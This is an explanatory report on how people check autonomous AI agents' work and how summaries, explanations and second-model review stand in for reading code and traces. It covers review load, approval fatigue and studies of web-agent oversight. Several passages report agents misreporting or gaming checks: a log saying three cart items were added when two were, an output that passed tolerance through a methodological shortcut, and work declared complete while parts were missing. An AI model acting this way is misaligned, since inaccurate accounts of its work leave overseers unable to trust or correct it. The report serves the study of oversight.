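# The verification bottleneck: how people check the work of autonomous AI agents, and how well explanations, summaries and second-model review replace reading it

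## What checking an agent's work involves, and why it is slow

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor and a command line for running other programs. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent told to "fix the login bug" makes a plan, acts on it, reads the results and acts again, sometimes for hours. The share of software developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow surveys cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026).

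Each run leaves a trace, which records what the agent saw, the reasoning it wrote, the actions it took and their results. To check the work, a person can read the trace or the work itself, such as the changed code or the web pages the agent visited. Both are forms of direct inspection, as opposed to reading an account of the trace or the work. Agents now produce work faster than people can inspect it, so checking limits how much of it anyone can safely use. This is called the verification bottleneck.

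Traces are long even for small jobs. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a study in which five cooperating agents answered a quiz question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

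### One change across six files

A program is a collection of text files, often thousands of them, which call on one another. When a programmer or an agent changes some of them, a tool displays the lines added and removed in each file. This display is called a diff. The author submits the diff with a written description as a pull request, and in code review another programmer reads it and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. An accepted change is merged into the project's main code. Most review tools list the changed files in alphabetical order (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, *Breaking the Alphabet*, 2026).

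Suppose an online shop asks an agent to add a feature that lets staff refund part of an order. The agent submits a pull request that changes six files.

| File, in the order the reviewer sees it | What the new lines do |
|---|---|
| api/refunds | Take the amount that a member of staff types, in dollars, and pass it on |
| docs/refunds | Explain the new button to staff |
| emails/refund_notice | Tell the customer how much money is coming back |
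| orders/order | Record the refund on the order |
| payments/card | Send the number received to the card company, as an amount in cents |
| tests/refunds | Test api/refunds and payments/card, each on its own |

Each file is correct on its own. For a $40 refund, api/refunds passes on the number 40. The card company counts in cents, so payments/card treats that number as cents and the customer gets 40 cents. The automatic tests still pass, because one checks that entering 40 passes on 40 and another checks that 4000 produces a $40 refund. To notice the fault, a reviewer has to remember that api/refunds uses dollars while reading through three unrelated files, then check whether payments/card uses the same unit.

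### Volume

In another invented example, five reviewers who each read 300 lines an hour for two hours a day cover 5 × 300 × 2 = 3,000 lines a day. If the team's agents produce 12,000 lines a day, 9,000 go unread, and after twenty working days the total is 180,000. To read everything at the same pace, all five would have to review for eight hours a day, which would leave no time for other work.

For most of the history of programming, writing code took longer than reading it, so experienced engineers could keep up with what their junior colleagues produced. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls this a happy accident. Now that agents write code faster than people can read it, a team either slows the agents down, merges code that nobody has read, or lets the review queue grow. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, reports that the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500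 pull requests open at once. After a while, many such requests are too out of date to merge. Of the 203 agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Wu and colleagues recruited them through social media and a paid panel, so the figure describes people who already use agents a good deal, not the whole profession.

Reviewers also give less attention to each file in a larger change. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests and found that each additional file lowered the odds of any given file receiving a reviewer comment by about 8.7%. If that ratio holds throughout, ten more files reduce the odds to about 40% of their starting value. However, comments are a poor measure of protection. In the same data, files with more comments were no less likely to appear in later bug fixes.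 Changes of around ten files had fewer later bugs than very small or very large ones, so splitting work into tiny pieces is not a sure remedy. The paper suggests that a very small change may not give the reviewer enough context to judge it.

### What reading the lines does not settle

More reviewers would close the gap in lines read, but they would not make the 40-cent refund much easier to see, because spotting it depends on memory. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Baum and colleagues that linked reviewers' working memory to their success in finding defects spread across distant parts of the code, and only weakly to their success with other defects. The 2022 paper's own experiment gave 106 developers a five-file change with two unrelated defects, one in the first file and one in the last, and swapped the two files for part of the group.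 One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level. Reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding it when its file came last. Position made no difference to the other defect, a missing command that let the program run on into the wrong case. No file in that experiment had more than 63 lines, which is short compared with what agents submit.

When Rahman and colleagues asked developers what makes a change to several files hard to review, the most common difficulty was working out its effects across files, which accounted for 836 of 2,093 answers. One reviewer described this as "getting the whole changeset into my head at once."

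Another 312 answers concerned completeness, including files that should have changed but did not. The refund change has such a gap. The shop's monthly sales report subtracts full refunds from income but has no rule for partial ones, so it will now overstate what the shop earned. The agent never edited the report's file, so the file isn't in the diff, and nothing there would alert a reader to the problem. Finding an omission requires knowledge of the rest of the program, which reviewers of unfamiliar code lack.

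The intent behind a change is often missing too. If new code keeps the delivery charge whenever staff refund part of an order, the reviewer may not know whether that is the shop's policy or the agent's guess. A human author could answer, but Osmani observes that an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. One developer Osmani quotes felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani thinks better tools can solve this by attaching a log of decisions to the pull request. Such a log would help reviewers understand how the agent did the job and could alert them to the question about delivery charges, but only the shop can answer it.

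Some of the agent's choices are visible in the diff, but nobody has pointed them out. The refund code might retry a failed payment up to three times, which would pay a customer twice if the card company's first reply was merely late. The pull request's description leaves this out, and no test covers it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research software in which the documentation requires a program to score answers by exact match, but the changed code scores them by similarity of meaning. The existing tests still pass, although every score now means something different.

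### Attention when most items are fine

People who supervise automatic systems often stop paying attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft, cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Employers tried to keep operators attentive by having them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the decisions exceed human judgement.

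Reading code is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour figure does not carry over, but the findings on reliability probably apply better. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking and thinking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow the system's wrong advice. Accepting an AI's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. Complacency, a related idea, means checking too seldom. According to the research that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews, experts show complacency as well as novices, and it is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment in that review, people caught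 more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, on doctors who use decision software, adds that errors are harder to catch when doctors have several tasks at once or are near the end of a shift.

If this holds for agents, a better agent will make fewer errors, but the person checking its work will be less likely to find the ones that remain.

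### Approving one action at a time

The best numbers on this come from permission requests. Many coding agents ask the user for approval before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without reading. But users reject 39% of the plans the same agent proposes, which suggests that they do read and object when they get one document about the whole task instead of many small requests.

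In a controlled test, Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one request displayed a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them more careless than they would be at work. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were the same throughout, but the fall may partly reflect that testers who click quickly get through more requests.

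*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic's engineers, calls this habit approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not clearly more careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily produce.

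Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge an agent's action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" allows everything in the script to run.

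### Data & Society's argument

Passi and Singh use weaknesses of this kind to make a general case against relying on a "human in the loop". People have always handed actions over to machines, but with an agent they also hand over judgement about how to do the task. Things can go wrong at every step between the user's goal, the agent's plan and the execution of that plan, a problem Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap. To supervise an agent despite this gap, a person needs to know what it can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, but builders mostly supply only a way to intervene, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

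Their main example comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speeds, then average across flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the researchers went through the run, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong number on another set of flies.

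The laboratory caught this by auditing the run afterwards, which is the most common form of oversight but comes too late if the harm is already done. Someone watching an agent live has to interpret the same amount of detail under time pressure. A user who tries to steer it beforehand with detailed instructions has to foresee its mistakes, and past some point has done most of the thinking and might as well do the task. Passi and Singh conclude that companies create "moral crumple zones" when they keep a person formally in charge without giving them time, information or authority. This is an existing term for people who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and they want organisations that deploy agents to provide time, training, access to logs and the authority to halt a run.

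This evidence comes from a close study of one laboratory whose staff examine agents' runs as part of their job. It shows that such failures happen and how they go unnoticed, but not how often. The proposal also creates a problem, because more observation means more to read. Passi and Singh recognize this and ask for a few well-chosen cues instead of complete logs. Someone or something then has to choose the cues, and the user has to trust the choice.

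### Missed defects, and when checking does not pay

Recall is the share of real defects that a reviewer finds. The expected number of missed defects is

missed = defects × (1 − recall).

Suppose the 12,000 lines in the earlier example contain 60 defects, spread evenly. The five reviewers read a quarter of the lines and find half of the defects there, or 7.5 on average. Their recall over the whole day's output is therefore 12.5%, and they miss 52.5 defects. A much weaker check, with a recall of 30% but applied to every line, would miss 42, so a mediocre automatic reviewer can be worth having. However, this calculation weights all defects equally, and people who know which quarter of the code handles money will do better than it implies. Real reviewers also miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews failed to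 identify bugs in changes that were later approved.

False alarms also take time to check. Precision is the share of a reviewer's reports that are real defects. If a tool makes 20 reports on code with 30 defects, and 12 of the reports are correct, its precision is 60% (12 of 20) and its recall, the share of defects it finds, is 40% (12 of 30). Researchers often combine the two in a harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 48%. F1 gives both equal weight, so it is better suited to comparing tools than to making decisions about a payment system, where one missed defect may be worse than fifty false alarms.

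Checking costs more than doing the task oneself when

time to instruct + time to check + (chance of repair × time to repair) > time to do it by hand.

Suppose a task would take a person 60 minutes. If delegating it requires 10 minutes of instruction and 35 minutes of checking, with a 40% chance of a 45-minute repair, the expected total is 10 + 35 + 18 = 63 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task directly. If checking took only 10 minutes, the expected total would fall to 38 minutes, saving 22. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on the harm later caused by faults the shorter check misses, which nobody knows at the time.

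Developers make this calculation informally. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. 41% often find missing or broken parts in work that the agent has declared complete. Still, 83% said that agents reduce their workload. By contrast, Bainbridge reports a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer's help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

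### What people use in place of reading

People shorten the checking by relying on something other than the work itself. Each substitute moves the trust to a different place.

| Substitute | What it is | What the person has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A shortened account of what the agent did, by that agent or another model | That it is accurate and leaves out nothing important |
| Explanation | An account, on request, of how a piece of work functions or why the agent did it that way | That it fits the actual work, and that one would notice if it did not |
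| Self-review | The same model judges work that it produced | That the model can detect its own mistakes |
| Second-model review | A different model judges the work | That the two models do not overlook the same things |
| Test | A program runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones | That the inputs and expected results cover what matters |
| Proof | A machine checks a mathematical demonstration that the code meets a written specification | That the specification matches what the user wants |

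Using a second model as a reviewer risks correlated errors, meaning errors that both reviewers tend to make on the same items. If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects independently, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss exactly the same defects, together they still miss 40%, and the second review makes people more confident without catching any more defects.

Tests and proofs do not depend on a model's opinion, but a person or a model still has to decide what to test or prove. The shop's tests were correct about both api/refunds and payments/card. Even with a correct proof that payments/card always sends the card company exactly the number of cents it receives, the customer would still get 40 cents. To catch the fault, someone has to write down the requirement for the whole program, which is that when a member of staff types 40, the customer gets 40 dollars back.

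## A software company that doubled its output with AI

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers asking them to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using its own records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The unnamed company has several hundred engineers and sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. Because it set no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools, He, Agarwal and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what other companies can expect.

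The company reached its target in April 2026, the tenth month after the email. Developers active that month opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each, up from 21.2 in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as the work of AI.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. Without that subtraction, the effects of everything else that changed in the months around the email would have been attributed to AI. Simply comparing users with non-users would also have been misleading, because the early users were already far more productive before they started using AI.

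Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, a rise of 30%. Over the same period, colleagues whose AI use stayed the same go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The method credits AI with 1.3 / 1.1 = 1.18, or an 18% increase. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people start at different times. The main version, slightly simplified, is

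log(pull requests) = developer + month + β × (uses AI this month) + δ × log(1 + lines AI has written for this developer so far).

The "developer" term controls for lasting differences between people, and the "month" term controls for anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or pressure from management. β measures the jump when someone starts using AI, and δ measures any further gain as they use it more.

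Output barely changed when the email was sent. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among users and non-users alike. Some of it may have come from better models or from AI tools that the company's usage logs didn't record, but nobody can tell from these data. He et al. conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by 1.5 to 2.1.

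Even the lower figure is uncertain. The method assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. The two groups' output did follow similar trends before adoption, which supports the assumption. But an engineer who becomes enthusiastic about AI may also start working harder in the same month. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, give average effects of 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this could partly be because productive people use AI more.

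The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The larger pull requests might still contain wordier code rather than more useful code, and He and colleagues had no measure of the added code's value.

### Where the extra reviewing went

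The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. To cope, the company relied mostly on automated reviewers, which are AI tools that read a pull request and post comments. Within months of the email, these tools covered more pull requests than people did.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | April 2026 |
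|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Silent approvals stayed at about half of the total (last row), but the total grew much larger. The median reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals each month as before, while still commenting on only about three pull requests a month. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, and they approved the work beyond it without comment.

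By a rough calculation, people reviewed more pull requests in total, but the number they didn't review grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If 11% of the first group and 32% of the second had no human review, the number without one rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65.

An experienced reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read the code and found nothing to add, especially if an automated reviewer has already pointed out the small faults. Still, waiting times suggest that the company did not find a faster way for people to review. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting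 times across the whole company fell in 2026 because fewer pull requests received written human comments. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

### Why flat revert rates are weak reassurance

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests by the end than at the start. If less human review let more faulty code through, engineers should have had to undo or repair more of it.

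He and his colleagues also looked for repairs by checking whether the author of each merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same project within seven days. Authors did so about five percentage points more often after pull requests labelled as AI's work. However, they also opened new features more often, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 points. A faulty change gives nobody a reason to add a feature, so these authors were just busier. The results were much the same over fourteen days.

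One explanation is that the company lost little by removing some human reviews. Human reviewers miss many bugs even when they have time, as the Mozilla figures showed, so removing reviews may let through fewer extra bugs than one would expect. The automated reviewers may also have caught some of the bugs people would have found, although He and colleagues did not measure the tools' accuracy.

But these measures could also miss a good deal of harm. An engineer reverts a change only after somebody notices the fault. In the refund example, a customer who gets 40 cents back instead of $40 will probably complain that week, but the sales report that overstates the shop's income could stay wrong for a year. When fewer people read the code, fewer can notice such a fault, so less review could even lower the number of reverts. The search for repairs also leaves out fixes by other engineers and fixes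 the author makes after two weeks.

At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. This is not clearly good news, because they might have been repairing new bugs rather than clearing old ones they had never had time for. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell which. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they do not rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain because nobody understands it.

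### More code, fewer extra releases

This company was unusually keen on AI, so its results may not hold elsewhere. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared what the two did afterwards.

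Among developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work without supervision, the number of lines of code rose about seventeenfold. The increase was much smaller at later stages of the work. These developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) and opened about 2.5 times as many pull requests as before, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install).

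Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with what economists call weak links. If each stage of production needs both AI's output and human effort, the scarcer one limits the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human effort. A simplified version, in which code and effort count equally, gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

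If both inputs start at 1, doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. When several such stages follow one another, the gain shrinks at each stage.

The 30% figure does not show how much review alone holds back output, because teams also have to decide what to build and when to release it, and a single release can contain more features than it used to. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Some of the missing output may be software that few people wanted.

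### What happened at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, come closer to measuring review itself in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). They used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work, to compare firms before and after the adoption of AI tools. The paper's 14 November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), a blog post summarising it.

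After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 44% more lines of code and opened 35.7% more pull requests. They completed 13.7% more of the tasks on their firms' lists, a result Chen and Stratton call borderline. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to go from submission to approval, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

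So reviewers at these firms seem to have responded to the increase in code by reviewing more slowly and commenting more, whereas those at the company with the doubling target increasingly approved without comment. Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams end up approving changes without real review, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. The target may explain part of the difference, because counting merged pull requests gives engineers a reason to approve quickly, and most firms in the Jellyfish data probably had no such target. Automated reviewers alone are unlikely to explain it, since 79.1% of the 655 firms had also adopted them and people there still wrote most of the reviews.

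Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. But Woodruff points out that firms that pay for this kind of tracking may be more disciplined than others, and that the data do not include outages.

Industry figures are much more alarming. Osmani cites a report by Faros AI in which median review time rose by 441.5% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. Pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%, and teams with mature engineering practices fared no better than others. As Osmani notes, Faros sells products in this market, so it benefits when managers worry about review. The rise in skipped reviews fits what happened at the company with the target, but the rise in incidents is far worse than anything the academic studies found.

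### Too few reviewers or worse drafts

Review could be slow because the firm has too few reviewers for the amount of code, in which case it needs more reviewing time. It could also be slow because each piece of code arrives in a worse state and takes more work to fix. In that case, the people who submit it need to check their work before anyone else sees it.

Waiting times support the first explanation. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, pull requests waited 59.9% longer before a reviewer started on them. Adding reviewers is difficult, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a new employee takes time to learn it. Chen and Stratton interviewed one junior engineer on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague reviewed them about once a week.

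Longer waits alone would not explain why reviewers also asked for more corrections. The August version of Chen and Stratton's paper reports that a larger share of code updates needed revision after firms adopted agents. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated trade article about that version, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled. Pull requests stayed about the same size, so larger changes cannot explain the increase. The article concludes that poor drafts are the main problem and that hiring reviewers, or adding an AI one, may address the wrong cause.

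That conclusion goes too far, because reviewers may also have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that senior staff at the engineer's company had to approve all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. A senior reviewer might ask for more corrections to code of the same quality. At their company, however, He et al. found that pull requests labelled as AI's work took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, but did not go through more rounds of review. This looks more like a shortage of reviewers' time than a rise in rework.

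The two causes also add to each other, since every correction sends the code back to the same reviewers. Suppose a team used to receive 100 pull requests a month and sent 20 back once, which made 120 readings. If it now receives 136 and sends 40% back once, it has to do about 190. The extra volume alone would have raised the total to about 163, so volume accounts for 43 of the 70 extra readings and poorer drafts for the other 27. Fixing only one of the two causes would still leave the reviewers with more to read than before.

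Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that managers will try to reach the larger figure by approving more code automatically. Review would then look faster in a firm's records even if nobody understood the changes anymore.

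### How reviewers have adapted

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company about code review. Most of the 24 had heavy review loads. The researchers then surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. About 9% of the people they contacted answered, and those with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to do so.

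Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI wrote code, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This is partly because AI tools deal with small faults first, and partly because reviewers cannot keep up with the amount of code. More respondents agreed (56%) than disagreed (15%) that they spent more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. Developers also discuss designs less often in advance, so a reviewer may first see a design when the code is already finished.

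Intent is harder to check when the author cannot explain it. In the survey, 49% of respondents said that authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before, while 26% said less often. One interviewee who asked authors about their choices kept hearing that "AI just did this". But pull request descriptions seem to have improved. Only 20% of respondents said that descriptions lacked needed context more often, while 47% said less often. Interviewees complained, however, that many descriptions still did not say why the author had made the change.

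More than half of respondents (56%) found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than before AI, and 22% found it easier. Nearly half (47%) said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said the opposite. One interviewee described pressure from authors in a hurry, saying "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Newman and colleagues used four measures of how much respondents used or saw AI review, and none was linked to less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. This does not show that the tools fail, because the most overloaded reviewers have the strongest reason to try them, and almost everybody at the company had encountered AI review in some form, which left few people to compare with. Most respondents thought the tools helped, with 78% reporting better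 reviews and 68% faster ones. These findings could both be true if AI saves time on each pull request but the number of pull requests grows enough to offset the savings.

Survey respondents also named the changes to working practices that they thought had helped most, choosing up to two from those they had used or seen in use.

| Practice | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
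| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors give more context on their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors ask for review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The company offers training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |
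| Meetings or messages about good review habits | 22% | 3% |

This ranking favors common practices, because people could only choose ones they had encountered. The clearest example is training, which only 12% had encountered, but roughly four in five of those put it in their top two. Meetings about good habits did poorly even among people who had seen them tried. These are opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any practice caught more bugs or shortened the queue.

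Asked how they manage their attention, 57% of respondents said they had become more selective about what they read within a pull request. Others set aside more time or reviewed a smaller part of the code, and respondents rated all three approaches about equally helpful. Concentrating on a smaller area helps a reviewer get to know it, but it can also leave fewer people who understand how the areas interact, and the refund bug was in one of those interactions.

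Newman and colleagues recommend that programmers put their code through several rounds of AI review before asking a person to review it. This would spare reviewers many small faults and make programmers spend time on code that they might otherwise pass on unread. It also moves part of the checking to the programmer, so some of the time saved in writing the code is spent reading it. The approach works less well for the programmers who need it most, because someone who cannot explain what the agent wrote is less able to judge whether the AI reviewer's comments are right.

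## People checking a web agent's record of its steps

When an agent searches the web or fills a shopping cart, the person who asked for the work has no diff to review and must judge whether the answer is right from the answer itself and a record of how the agent reached it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described restricting an agent in advance, planning with it, watching it run and reviewing its work afterwards. For web errands, reviewing afterwards probably matters most, because people delegate them so they can do something else in the meantime.

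*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies for Microsoft Research on how well people check a web agent's work. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. Participants used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. Its record shows the agent's plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and regular screenshots of the browser. Clicking an action opens the matching screenshot.

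### The aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The researchers had designed the tasks to cause occasional errors. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, but ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

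The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer.

An estimate like this is hard to spot in the result. Suppose, with invented prices, that an adult pays $40 a day, the five-year-old pays $28, the two-year-old gets in free and the annual passes cost $300 altogether. Four visits cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 28) = $432, so the passes save $132. If the agent guesses $20 for the five-year-old, the visits cost $400 and the passes save $100. Both answers look sensible and the arithmetic is correct, so the only way to find the error is to check where the $20 came from.

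The question also left some choices open. Of the three participants who noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The ten failures therefore do not measure how often people overlook errors, because in some of them the person saw a problem and the agent could not fix it.

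The easiest task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and eight of nine completed attempts succeeded. In the ninth, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the missing item.

Participants found the record long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the record only when something in the answer seemed unlikely. This would catch an implausible error, such as a $9,000 saving on aquarium tickets, but miss a plausible one, such as a $100 saving. Others had doubts but did not pursue them. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and trusted the answer anyway.

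### Three shorter versions of the record

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. The first was a flowchart of the main actions in order. The second was a short written account with citations, in which clicking an underlined phrase opened a screenshot that supported it. The third was a list of requirements and assumptions, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, such as a search for Friday trains showing only Friday trains. An assumption is a choice the agent made because the user had not specified it, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

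Participants saw a finished task, the agent's answer and one of the displays, and could also open the full record. They then said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given.

| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6 min 31 s |
| Account with citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6 min 30 s |
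| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8 min 45 s |

The list did best, but the comparison is weak. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the errors shown with the list may have been easier to spot. The scoring also differed slightly. The researchers accepted "impossible to confirm" as a right response to both wrong answers shown with citations, but to only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

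The list was also the slowest to use, which may help explain its result. Some participants found it confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events. Participants went back to the full record eight times when using the list, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. They may have found some of the errors because they went back to the record more often, or because they spent two more minutes on the task.

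### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another found it logical that the agent had visited the website and then its directory of people.

People who check an agent's work from a flowchart of its steps are mostly judging its plan. An agent can choose the right website, open the right page and then read the wrong line. In one of the flowchart tasks, the agent had to find the dog genome files that were the most recent in May 2020. It returned a link to a real genome database, but to the wrong files. The flowchart of a failed search like this can look almost the same as that of a successful one.

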